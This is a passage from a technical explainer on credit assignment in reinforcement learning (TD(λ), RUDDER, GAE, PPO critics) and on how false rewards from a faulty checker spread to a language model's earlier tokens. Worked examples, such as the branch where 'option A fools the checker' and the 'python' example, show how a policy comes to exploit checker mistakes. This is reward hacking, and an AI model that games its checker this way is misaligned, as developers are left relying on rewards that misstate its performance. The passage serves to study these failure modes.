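$$S_n = \lambda^n\varepsilon + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1} S_{n-k}$$

For the last state, n = 0, the formula gives S_0 = ε. Suppose the sum is ε for every state closer to the end than n. The weights on the right are λⁿ and (1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − λⁿ, which add up to 1, so S_n = ε. By induction, the sum is ε for every state. With a discount γ, the same argument gives γⁿε. Both results hold for every λ.

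It also follows that if the checker makes the same mistake in every episode, the shifts from each wrong reward overlap and eventually add up to ε in every state. If the checker errs by ε in a fixed fraction p of episodes, independently of everything else, every value shifts by pε on average. A lower λ delays a systematic error but doesn't reduce its eventual size.

Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, prove a related result for processes whose paths may branch but never return to a state. They slightly modify TD(λ) to remove the influence of the starting values, which would otherwise bias the estimates when λ < 1. The expected reward j steps ahead then has a total weight of γʲ in a state's average estimate, whatever λ is.

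Random errors behave differently, because a slower response averages more of them together. Suppose every final reward carries an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On the chain with α = 0.5, the estimated value of the state four steps before the last eventually fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.58σ under Monte Carlo and 0.31σ under TD(0). The last state's estimate fluctuates by 0.58σ under both. Monte Carlo could match the 0.31σ with a step size of about 0.18, so on a single path TD(0) has this advantage only because it learns the earlier state's value more slowly.

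The totals are also equal only if the policy stays fixed. If the policy changes while the values are wrong, the agent may stop visiting some states, and their values will stay wrong. A sharp, immediate shift and a small, lingering one can therefore have different effects even if their totals are equal.

### Where paths meet

On a single path, every episode that reaches a late state has also passed through the early ones. But when several paths lead to the same state, TD can use more data than Monte Carlo. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A starting state offers several actions, each leading to a different state. Each of those states leads to one of two further states, which both lead to a common state, q. After q, the episode ends with a random reward of variance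 σ².

With ten possible first actions and 100 episodes, about ten episodes pass through each state that follows the first action. Monte Carlo estimates each state's value from its own ten rewards, with a variance of σ²/10. All 100 episodes pass through q, so the estimate there has a variance of σ²/100. Once TD has converged on this data, all ten earlier states have the same estimate as q, and therefore the same smaller variance. In general, TD reduces the variance by a factor equal to the number of first actions.

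Suppose that one of the 100 rewards is wrong by ε. Monte Carlo shifts the value estimate of the state on that episode's path by ε/10 and leaves the other nine unchanged, while TD shifts all ten by ε/100. The total shift is ε/10 in both cases, but TD spreads part of it to nine states that never occurred in the episode with the wrong reward.

Sharing the error this way is sensible if the first action had nothing to do with the mistake. But suppose the checker errs by ε only when the agent begins with action 3. Monte Carlo shifts only the value of the state after action 3, by ε, so its values correctly show which action raises the reported reward. TD shifts all ten states' values by ε/10, because the value at q is an average over all paths. The reward depends on the first action, which q doesn't record, and this violates the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to the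 future. The averaging happens to make the error harder to exploit, but it would hide a genuine benefit of action 3 just as well.

The number of other paths determines how much TD can gain. Grünewälder and Obermayer show that if every relevant path passes through the state in question and there is no discount, the Monte Carlo average over first visits in each episode is already the best unbiased estimate. The single-path chain meets this condition, and so does a tree, where each state has only one possible history. Text generation forms such a tree because each state contains the entire text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, so a table of values would have no paths to average across.

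### Leakage through a learned value function

If a neural network has learned to give two similar states similar values, updating one value also changes the other, even when no path connects the states. Penedones and colleagues describe how bootstrapping then spreads a local error to other states, a problem they call leakage.

In one example, a wall on a map separates a high-reward region from a low-reward one, and two points lie close together on opposite sides of it. The network can't represent such a sudden change in value, so it overestimates the point on the low-reward side. Under Monte Carlo, the overestimate stays near the wall. Under TD, it spreads across the low-reward region, because TD updates the states that lead to the overestimated point toward its value, then updates their predecessors in the same way.

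The rewards in this example are all correct, and the error comes entirely from the network. But a wrong reward on the high-reward side could spread the same way. It would raise a value near the wall, the network would raise the neighbouring value on the other side, and TD would pass that increase back along paths that never cross the wall.

The task and the amount of data determine whether leakage adds more error than the lower variance removes. In two-dimensional mazes with 5 to 100 training episodes, Monte Carlo was more accurate than TD on most maps when data was plentiful and less accurate when it was scarce. On four Atari games, TD did well at every amount of data. No intermediate λ worked well everywhere. λ = 0.75 was competitive on the mazes most prone to leakage but was always the worst choice in the Atari games.

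Adaptive TD, proposed by Penedones and colleagues, chooses between TD and Monte Carlo estimates for each update. It trains three networks on Monte Carlo returns and uses their disagreement to form a 95% confidence interval for each state's value. If the TD target falls inside the interval, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise it uses the middle of the interval. This can block an error that bootstrapping has carried in from other states. It doesn't help when a checker makes the same mistake every time, because the Monte Carlo returns contain that mistake too. Penedones and colleagues also warn that if the interval misses the true value, the method is forced towards wrong values and cannot recover.

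### States that recur

The trace defined earlier is an accumulating trace, which grows with every visit. A replacing trace resets to 1 at each visit. The two differ only if an agent can revisit a state within an episode.

If an agent revisits the same states before a false success, accumulating traces give those states much more credit than replacing traces do. For example, an agent might stay in one state for its last 20 steps and then receive a reward that is wrong by ε. All values start at 0, the correct reward is 0, α = 0.1, and γ = λ = 1. The accumulating trace reaches 20, so the state's value rises by 2ε. The replacing trace stays at 1, so the value rises by 0.1ε. With λ = 0.9, the increases are 0.88ε and 0.1ε.

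Grünewälder and Obermayer state that with λ = 1 and a step size of 1/i at the ith update, accumulating traces, the conventional kind, reproduce the Monte Carlo method that counts every visit to a state, while replacing traces reproduce the one that counts only the first visit in each episode. Singh and Sutton (1996) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* that the every-visit method is biased, while the first-visit method is unbiased and always has a lower mean squared error in the long run. The bias arises because repeated visits within an episode share most of their later rewards, so they are not independent samples. Both methods still converge to the correct value with enough data.

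Singh and Sutton also found that replacing traces improved performance on Mountain-Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and made the results less sensitive to parameter choices. For language models, replacing and accumulating traces are equivalent if each state has its own trace, because no state recurs.

### How much to bootstrap

The best amount of bootstrapping changes as the values improve. *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (Kearns and Singh, 2000) proves the first rigorous upper bounds on the error of TD methods as a function of the amount of experience. The bounds fall exponentially towards a floor, and both the rate and the floor depend strongly on k or λ.

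A simpler inequality shows where such a trade-off comes from. Let Δ be the largest error in the present values, and suppose the algorithm replaces every value with an average of fresh k-step returns. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \le \eta_k + \gamma^k \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

Here η_k is the largest sampling error that the averages would have if the later values were exactly right. The other term is the old error passed on by bootstrapping. If η_k stays the same from round to round, the bound after m rounds is at most

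$$\gamma^{km}\Delta_0 + \frac{\eta_k}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With γ = 0.9, the second part is 10η₁ for one-step returns and about 1.5η₁₀ for ten-step returns. A larger k removes old errors faster, but it usually increases η_k because each return contains more random rewards. A long return is therefore most useful early in training, when the values are poor, and a shorter one is better later. Kearns and Singh derive schedules that change k and λ during training, and predict that these schedules will do better than any fixed setting. Singh and Dayan, in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate the exact bias and variance of several TD methods after each episode and find that TD is sensitive to the step size and the trace parameter.

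A random reward error increases η_k, and more episodes reduce it. A systematic error doesn't appear in the inequality, because Δ measures the distance from the value under the reported reward. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, γᵏ is 1 and the inequality no longer guarantees improvement. The single-path chain still converges without a discount, because its episodes end and the last state learns directly from the reward.

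### Delayed rewards and RUDDER

In the chain calculation, the effect of a reward peaks after about n/α episodes, a number that grows in proportion to the delay. This seems to conflict with the well-known claim in *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay.

Their theorem concerns the first update that a state receives. If all values start at 0, a reward R first reaches the state n steps before the last after n further episodes, and shifts its value by αⁿ⁺¹R. This is the chain formula at m = n. For α = 0.5 and n = 9, the first shift is about 0.001R. But the shifts from that same reward peak at 0.093R after 17 and 18 further episodes, about 95 times the size of the first, so a tiny first update doesn't imply an exponentially long wait. The theorem's (γλ)ᵏ decay for an eligibility trace that carries a reward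 k steps back also describes only the immediate part of the effect.

Delays can be exponential under other conditions, for example when the step size shrinks. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a step size of 1/i at the ith update makes learning exponentially slow. Suppose every reward on the chain is correct and every value starts at 0. The first of ten states reaches half its correct value after 19 episodes if α is fixed at 0.5, but after roughly 9,000 if the step size is 1/i. In the 1/i case, each further step of delay multiplies the number of episodes by about 2.7. This happens because a 1/i step size makes each value an average of all its past targets. The early averages include many zeros from before the reward arrived, and each state passes these zeros on to the one before it.

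Branching paths also cause exponential delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider agents that follow random sequences of states, and treat a single repeated path as a separate case. Suppose each action except the last chooses between two continuations, and no two paths ever meet. An episode of ten actions can end in any of 2⁹ = 512 last states. With a table of values and TD(0), the first state can't approach its correct value until rewards have reached a large share of those last states. Monte Carlo doesn't need this coverage because every episode updates the first state directly.

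A second theorem in *RUDDER* describes a different problem that Monte Carlo has with delayed rewards. Without a discount, randomness in a late reward adds to the variance of the return at every earlier state that can lead to it. Going back from the end, the number of affected states at first grows exponentially, by a factor equal to the average number of predecessors per state. Once nearly all possible states at each step are affected, the number grows only linearly. A random error in the final reward spreads in the same way.

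Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested both theorems with a fixed policy in a grid world, using delays of 5 to 30 steps. They tracked how TD corrected its bias over 10,000 episodes at each delay. Under Monte Carlo, the number of state-action pairs whose variance exceeded a chosen threshold grew exponentially with the delay, as the theorem predicts for the early phase.

The RUDDER method avoids the long delay by moving the reward to the steps where it becomes predictable. A recurrent neural network reads an episode and predicts its total return at each step. Each step's new reward is the change in this prediction from the previous step. If the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a perfect network would give each action a reward equal to the change it made in the probability of success. On the paper's artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than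 Monte Carlo and exponentially faster than TD(λ). Adding it to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

The predictions rarely add up exactly to the actual reward. RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward after the last action, which keeps the episode's total unchanged. Suppose the network correctly predicts failure throughout the ten-token example, so that each prediction is 0. The checker's false reward of 1 then becomes the extra reward, and each of the ten tokens gets a redistributed reward of 0. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead divided the difference equally among all steps, which would give each token 0.1. These credits add up to the 1 that the checker gave, compared with a total of 10 under Monte Carlo.

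This protection depends on the network failing to predict the mistake. If the checker accepts every response containing "python", the network can learn from past episodes that the word leads to a reward. The prediction then jumps when the word appears, so RUDDER gives that token nearly the whole false reward immediately. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards within an episode leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a policy that was optimal only because it exploited the checker remains optimal.

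## How does GAE divide an early action's credit between the reward and the critic?

TD(λ) trains a value function on λ-returns. GAE uses the same averaging to compute Â_t, the multiplier in the policy update. A wrong final reward can then affect an early action's Â_t both directly, with a weight that shrinks with the action's distance from the final reward, and through the critic's values for later states, if the critic has learned to predict the wrong reward.

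### From k-step advantages to GAE

A k-step advantage is the k-step return minus V(s_t). It equals a sum of k TD errors:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

For k = 2, the γV(s_{t+1}) terms in δ_t + γδ_{t+1} cancel, leaving two observed rewards, the value two steps ahead and −V(s_t). The intermediate value terms in longer sums cancel in the same way.

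A small k gives less noise but relies more on the critic. Schulman and colleagues avoid choosing a single k by averaging over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. Their formula is an infinite series. In an episode that ends n steps after action t, every k above n gives the same result, the Monte Carlo return minus V(s_t), which therefore collects all the remaining weight. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write out this finite version:

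$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)} + \lambda^{n}\hat A_t^{(n+1)}$$

The TD error δ_{t+l} appears in every k-step advantage with k > l, and the weights of those advantages add up to λˡ. Collecting terms gives the usual form of GAE, the same weighted sum of TD errors as in TD(λ):

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Programs compute this in one pass from the last token of the response to the first, as Lambert describes. They start with the last TD error and, at each earlier token, multiply the running total by γλ and add that token's TD error. In the running example, only the last TD error is nonzero because the critic is untrained. At λ = 0.95, a common default for language models, the ten credits fall from 1 at the last token to 0.63 at the first. They add up to 8.0, compared with 10 under Monte Carlo.

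### How much weight the reward keeps

With γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the k-step return is simply V(s_{t+k}) for every k up to n. GAE then becomes

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward has weight λⁿ, and the weights on the critic's later values add up to the remaining 1 − λⁿ. Lowering λ moves weight from the reward to the critic. The table gives values of λⁿ.

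| λ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, GAE computes the credit for an action 100 steps before the end with 0.6% of the weight on the reward and 99.4% on the critic's values for later states. More than half of the total weight is on the critic's values for the next 14 states. In a thousand-token response, the reward has practically no direct effect on the credit for the opening tokens.

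Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, arrange the same terms as a series of changes in value:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\lambda^{l}\big[V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big] + \lambda^{n}\big[R - V(s_T)\big]$$

In this form, the reward directly affects credit only through its difference from the critic's last prediction. If the false reward is 1 and the critic already gives the nearly finished wrong answer a value of 0.9, the final bracket is only 0.1. The rest of the reward was already counted as a rise in the critic's value at some earlier token.

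### Before and after the critic learns the mistake

Suppose the critic's values are exactly right for the correct reward, and the checker then starts to make a systematic mistake that changes the final reward by ε. This changes the credit of an action n steps before the end by λⁿε. The correct reward also has a direct weight of only λⁿ, but the critic's later values supply the rest of its credit. An early action therefore keeps its full expected credit under the correct reward and receives only a small part of the error. The error's effect on early actions stays small only until the critic learns the mistake. A real change in what earns a reward would also have little effect on early actions until the critic learned it.

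Training removes this protection. Wang and colleagues show that a critic trained to minimize its squared error against observed returns converges on the expected return. With a faulty checker, that is the expected reported reward, mistakes included. Once the critic is exact in this sense, later TD errors average to zero whatever the action was, and the first one averages to the action's advantage:

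$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t]=0 \ \text{ for } l\ge 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A_t\mid s_t,a_t]=\mathbb{E}[\delta_t\mid s_t,a_t]=A^{\text{reported}}(s_t,a_t)$$

The result does not depend on λ. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states more generally that, with an exact value function, λ changes the variance of the policy gradient but not its expected direction. If the critic has learned a systematic reward error exactly, that error therefore reaches an early action in full, even at λ = 0, where the reward has no direct weight in the action's credit.

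A partly trained critic falls in between. Suppose it has learned a fraction f of the systematic error, and the same fraction in every state. The reward contributes λⁿ of the error to the action's expected credit, and the later values contribute f times the remaining weight:

$$\text{share of the error that reaches the action} = \lambda^{n} + f\,(1-\lambda^{n})$$

The current state's value V(s_t) also contains part of the error, but it is the same for every action in that state, so it acts as a baseline. At λ = 0.95 and n = 100, the share is 0.6% if the critic has learned none of the error, 11% if it has learned a tenth, and 50% if it has learned half. At λ = 1, the share is 100% regardless of what the critic has learned.

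How quickly f rises depends on how the critic is trained. Schulman and colleagues train theirs on Monte Carlo returns, so the wrong reward enters the target of every state in the episode at once, instead of moving back one state at a time as it does under TD(0). (They also tried λ-returns as targets and noticed no difference in performance.) Their algorithm computes the advantages before it updates the critic on the same batch. If the order were reversed, a critic that fitted the batch perfectly would make every TD error zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Because the critic hasn't yet learned from the batch, the first false reward of a new kind reaches early actions only with weight λⁿ. Later ones increasingly reach them through the critic.

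Random reward errors average to zero, so an exact critic never includes them. Each one enters through the last TD error and reaches an action n steps earlier with weight λⁿ. If a judge model's scores scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, an action 100 steps before the end receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.003 at λ = 0.95. With an exact critic, lowering λ reduces this noise without adding bias.

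### How far an inaccurate critic can distort the credit

*SeeUPO* (2026) gives an upper bound on GAE's bias. The bound is the largest critic error in any state, multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

For γ < 1, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers this factor from 1 + γ to 1, so the estimate becomes less sensitive to the critic. But at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the factor is 2 for every λ below 1, which would suggest that λ makes no difference there.

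The factor has this form because it is for an episode that never ends. For an episode with n steps left, the weights derived above give a factor of 2 − λⁿ at γ = 1. An error in V(s_t) contributes 1 to this factor but doesn't affect the average gradient. The remaining 1 − λⁿ is the critic's share of the weight, so the bias that can affect the policy does shrink as λ rises.

The *SeeUPO* bound is zero if the critic predicts the reported reward exactly, mistakes included.

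### A branch where one option fools the checker

Suppose action 4 of a ten-action response is a choice between two equally likely options, A and B. Both lead to wrong answers that deserve a reward of 0, but the checker gives 1 if the model takes option A and 0 if it takes option B. No other action affects the outcome, and the critic has learned the reported rewards exactly.

The value is 0.5 before the choice, then 1 after option A or 0 after option B. The only nonzero TD error is therefore δ_4, which is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The table shows the credit in an episode that takes option A, and option B reverses all the signs.

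| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | Average over many episodes with the same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.43 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.48 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 4 (option A) | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Actions 1 to 3 receive credit of ±0.5λ^(4−t), positive in half the episodes and negative in the other half. Since these actions don't affect which option comes next, this credit is noise that averages to zero, and lowering λ reduces it. Actions 5 to 10 receive no credit because the critic already predicts the verdict.

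With the exact critic, action 4 receives a credit of +0.5 for option A or −0.5 for option B at every λ, although its true advantage is 0 either way. The update makes option A more likely in both cases. At λ = 0, the final reward has no direct weight in this credit, which comes entirely from the critic's value of 1 for the state after option A. With an untrained critic that estimates 0 everywhere, the credit for option A would exceed that for option B by λ⁶ instead of 1, which is 0.74 at λ = 0.95 and 0 at λ = 0.

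As training continues, the credits change even though the checker stays the same. Once the policy chooses option A 90% of the time, the value before the choice is 0.9, so A receives +0.1 and B receives −0.9. When the policy always chooses A, every credit in the episode is 0, even though every answer receives an undeserved reward. Small advantages are therefore not evidence that the rewards are correct.

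The same pattern appears without a learned critic. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) arranges the sampled responses to a prompt as a tree and sets the value of each opening to the average reward of the responses that share it. The TD error is then zero except where sampled responses diverge. The paper's method, TEMPO, adds this TD error to the response's reward minus the group mean, and divides the sum by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight responses take option A and four take option B, with no other divergence before action 4, TEMPO gives option A a credit of +2 at action 4. GRPO would give +1 to that action and to every other token in those responses. TEMPO is designed to concentrate credit on the decision that determines the reward, which here is the decision that fools the checker.

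### An earlier action that leads to the branch

Suppose the policy also chooses between two routes at action 2, taking each half the time. The first leads to the branch at action 4, and on the second the checker correctly rejects every answer. In a programming task, the first route might be an approach that the tests cover poorly.

The exact critic assigns a value of 0.5 to the route that leads to the branch and 0 to the other route. The value before action 2 is 0.25, so the expected credit at every λ is +0.25 for choosing the route to the branch and −0.25 for choosing the other. Credit in individual episodes varies around these averages. At λ = 0.95, when an episode reaches the branch, action 2 receives a credit of +0.70 if the episode continues with option A and −0.20 if it continues with option B.

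Neither route ever produces a correct answer, so action 2 deserves no credit for choosing either one. Heading to the branch still earns credit because it makes a false reward more likely. That credit grows as the policy learns to choose option A. Once it always chooses A, the route to the branch has a value of 1, the value before action 2 is 0.5 (if the two routes are still equally likely), and the expected credit for heading to the branch doubles to +0.5. An exploitable error can therefore affect decisions made well before the action that triggers it, even when λ is so low that the reward has almost no direct weight in their credit.

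### The γ-just condition

Schulman and colleagues give a precise condition for when an advantage estimator can replace the true advantage. They call an estimator γ-just if the replacement leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\hat A_t - A_t^{\gamma}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big] = 0$$

Here A_t^γ is the action's advantage when later rewards are discounted by γ, so the inner brackets contain the estimation error, which must not change the average gradient. This condition is weaker than unbiasedness, because a γ-just estimator can be wrong by any amount that depends only on the state.

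"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" proves that an estimator is γ-just if it has the form Q_t − b_t. Q_t may use anything in the episode from step t onwards, but its average given state s_t and action a_t must equal the expected discounted return. b_t may be any function of the current state and earlier states and actions. In the proof, averaging over what happens after a_t turns Q_t into the expected return, and b_t drops out as any baseline does.

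This is why an error in V(s_t) has different consequences from an error in a later critic value. In GAE, V(s_t) is part of b_t, so GAE can be γ-just even if V(s_t) is wrong. The later values V(s_{t+1}), V(s_{t+2}) and so on depend on the action, so they are part of Q_t and have to be right on average. At λ = 1 they drop out of the formula, so GAE is γ-just with any critic. At λ = 0, Schulman and colleagues guarantee that GAE is γ-just only if the critic is exact.

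The name includes "γ" because discounting already changes the objective. Schulman and colleagues want to maximize the undiscounted total reward and use γ only to reduce variance. Setting γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas setting λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. They found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably for this reason.

Once the critic has learned a reward error, γ therefore still reduces the error's effect on early actions, but λ does not reduce it on average. With an exact critic, γ = 0.99 and episodes of fixed length, an action 100 steps before the end receives 37% of its undiscounted advantage, whether that advantage comes from correct rewards or from errors. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, it receives 100% on average.

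### The response function

Schulman and colleagues also describe how an action's effect on rewards is spread over time. Their response function is the change in the expected reward l steps later that results from choosing a particular action:

$$\chi(l; s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t]$$

Multiplying each term of the response function by γˡ and summing gives the discounted advantage. If the only reward comes at the end, the response function is zero except at l = n. A reward error ε also enters only at l = n, where it adds E[ε | s_t, a_t] − E[ε | s_t]. The error distorts the advantage only if this difference is nonzero.

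A good critic moves this response forward in time. Consider a general change to the rewards, known as reward shaping, in which Φ can be any function of the state:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Shaping doesn't change the discounted advantage of any action. If Φ is the critic's value function, the shaped reward is the TD error, so GAE is a sum of shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. With an exact critic, the response function of the shaped rewards is zero except at l = 0, so the whole expected effect of an action appears immediately. In the branch example, the response to action 4 moves from l = 6, when the checker returns its result, to l = 0.

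The steeper discount, γλ, is meant to reduce noise. If the critic has moved most of an action's effect to the first few steps, the TD errors that come much later are mainly noise. Schulman and colleagues put the cutoff at roughly 1/(1 − γλ) steps. At γ = 1, that is 20 steps for λ = 0.95, 100 for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. The cutoff is gradual. A TD error at that distance keeps about 37% of its weight, and one three times as far away keeps about 5%.

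GAE mostly discards a reward error that the critic has not learned when it estimates the advantage of an early action in a long response, because the error lies far beyond the cutoff. Once the critic has learned the error exactly, the error's expected effect is in the l = 0 term, which λ does not discount, so no choice of λ reduces it.

### The original experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on four simulated control tasks. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy.

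The simplest task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each batch contained 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the results were averages over 21 runs. The best settings were γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99.

In the main task, a simulated two-legged robot with 10 actuated joints learned to walk. Over nine runs, it learned best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. It developed a fast, stable gait after 1,000 updates, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time. Tests on the other two tasks were more limited and kept γ at 0.995. For a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 worked better than either λ = 0 or a baseline that ignored the state. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well. The paper concludes that a λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually works best, and that λ = 0 causes too much bias.

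The three robot tasks gave a reward at every step, 100 times per simulated second. The walking robot's reward was its forward speed plus a constant 0.2 for staying upright, minus small penalties for joint torques and hard impacts. In the standing task, the main penalty depended on the height of the head. Much of an action's effect on speed or height shows up in the next few rewards, so it can be measured from the rewards themselves before GAE's γλ discount shrinks them much.

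The best ranges for the walking robot correspond to a cutoff of 20 to 67 steps, or 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. If the same robot received only one reward, at the end of a full-length episode, even the highest of these settings would give that reward a direct weight of about 10⁻¹³ in the first action's credit. An early action's credit for the reward would come almost entirely through the critic, which would have no intermediate rewards to learn from. The recommended range for λ is therefore little evidence of what works with a terminal reward.

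### Control tasks with one reward at the end

Wei and colleagues tested terminal rewards more directly. They took two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, and gave the sum of the usual per-step rewards only after the last action. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 steps, and they adjusted λ to episode length. At 200 steps, the main settings were λ = 0.95, 0.99 and about 0.997, which weight the final reward at 0.004%, 14% and 51% in the first action's credit. They also ran λ = 1.

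For every batch size, scores at λ = 1 were within 0.004 of those at the highest setting below 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the lowest setting, PPO was often ahead of GRPO when batches were small, but GRPO had overtaken it by the largest batch size in five of the six combinations of task and length. PPO kept its lead up to larger batch sizes when it relied less on the critic. In the 200-step cheetah task, it was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size with both higher settings.

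To find out why, Wei and colleagues compared each method's gradient estimates with a reference gradient from about two million episodes. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where c is the cosine similarity between the method's average gradient and the true one, and ν measures its noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise but can't raise the result above c. In the cheetah task, every PPO setting had a lower c than GRPO, and the setting that relied most on the critic lost more of it as training went on. PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. The "true" gradient here is the gradient of the reward as paid. All the rewards in these tests were correct, but with a faulty reward, a c close to 1 would mean that the average update follows the faulty reward closely.

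In these tests, the critic also received the total reward earned so far in the episode, along with the state. This made its task easier because that total is part of the final reward it had to predict. A critic for a language model usually has no such running score and has to predict from the text of a half-finished answer whether the checker will accept the result.

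## What errors does the critic add when PPO fine-tunes a language model?

Engineers usually start a language model's critic from an existing network, which can give the critic a large error before training begins. If λ is below 1, this error can bias the policy update even when every reward is correct.

### Why unfinished text scores too low

The critic is usually initialized from the reward model, the network that scores finished responses. Lambert traces this practice to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, follows it even where a checker supplies the rewards. The main alternative is to initialize the critic from the language model before reinforcement learning and add a randomly initialized output layer.

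A reward model and a critic both read text and output a number, but a reward model is trained to compare finished responses using only the score at the token that ends each one. This training doesn't determine the scores at earlier tokens. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list the scores that a one-billion-parameter reward model gave to the tokens of a summary. The first six range from −4.5 to −7.0. The last word scores −1.8, the question mark after it 0.24, and the end token 0.65, which is the actual reward. In all the responses they examined, the scores before the end token were almost always negative.

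Engineers already distrust a reward model's scores for unfinished responses as rewards. If a response reaches the length limit without an end token, training code often replaces the reward model's score with a fixed penalty, which is −10 in *Tulu 3*. Yet when the critic is copied from the reward model, its initial value estimates are scores of this kind.

Initializing the critic from the reward model can still work. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that it can greatly improve the first policy updates. They used it with λ = 0.95, and a GPT judge preferred their best model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens. The rewards also came from the same reward model, so the critic at least started on the right scale.

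### How the critic's error becomes credit

Suppose the true value is the same throughout a response. The critic's estimate starts too low and rises by d per token until it is correct at the last state, s_T. Every TD error except the last is then d, and with a final reward of R, GAE gives

$$\hat A_t = d\,\frac{1-\lambda^{n}}{1-\lambda} + \lambda^{n}\,[R - V(s_T)]$$

The first term is a false advantage unrelated to the reward. It is zero for the last token, about 10d for a token 14 steps earlier at λ = 0.95, and close to d/(1 − λ) = 20d for tokens far from the end. If the critic starts 1 too low in a response of 1,000 tokens, d is 0.001 and most tokens get a false advantage of about 0.02. This can matter if the real advantages are small too, because PPO code usually divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation.

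If every possible next token received the same false advantage, it would act as a baseline and cancel on average. The end token receives a different amount because no text follows it, so its credit is R − V(s_t), with no later value estimates. In a state where the response would otherwise continue for n more steps, V(s_t) is too low by nd. Ending the response there therefore gains nd of false advantage, while continuing gains only the first term of the formula. With n = 100 and λ = 0.95, ending gains 100d and continuing gains 19.9d, so the critic's error favours ending by about 80d, whatever the rewards are. It also favours tokens that bring the end closer, though by less. At λ = 1, both choices gain nd, so the error no longer favours ending.

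This comparison follows from the GAE formula and assumes that the critic's values rise steadily, which may not be true of real critics. In the printed summary, almost all of the rise comes in the last few tokens. With those values and λ = 0.95, GAE would give the fourth token from the end a credit of +4.9, although the reward for the whole summary was 0.65. In this case the false credit is largest near the end, and the 20d figure does not apply.

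### VC-PPO and the collapse in response length

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (March 2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance described how this error affects models that reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then trained it with PPO, mainly on competition mathematics. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. With the two common defaults, λ = 0.95 and a critic initialized from a reward model, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and test scores fell.

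Nothing obvious in the checker favoured short responses, so Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position. The earlier a token came, the more its advantage was biased upward. They conclude that this bias makes the policy favour early tokens, which shortens the responses. But a bias that depended only on position would mostly act as a baseline, so the false gain from ending early explains the collapse more directly.

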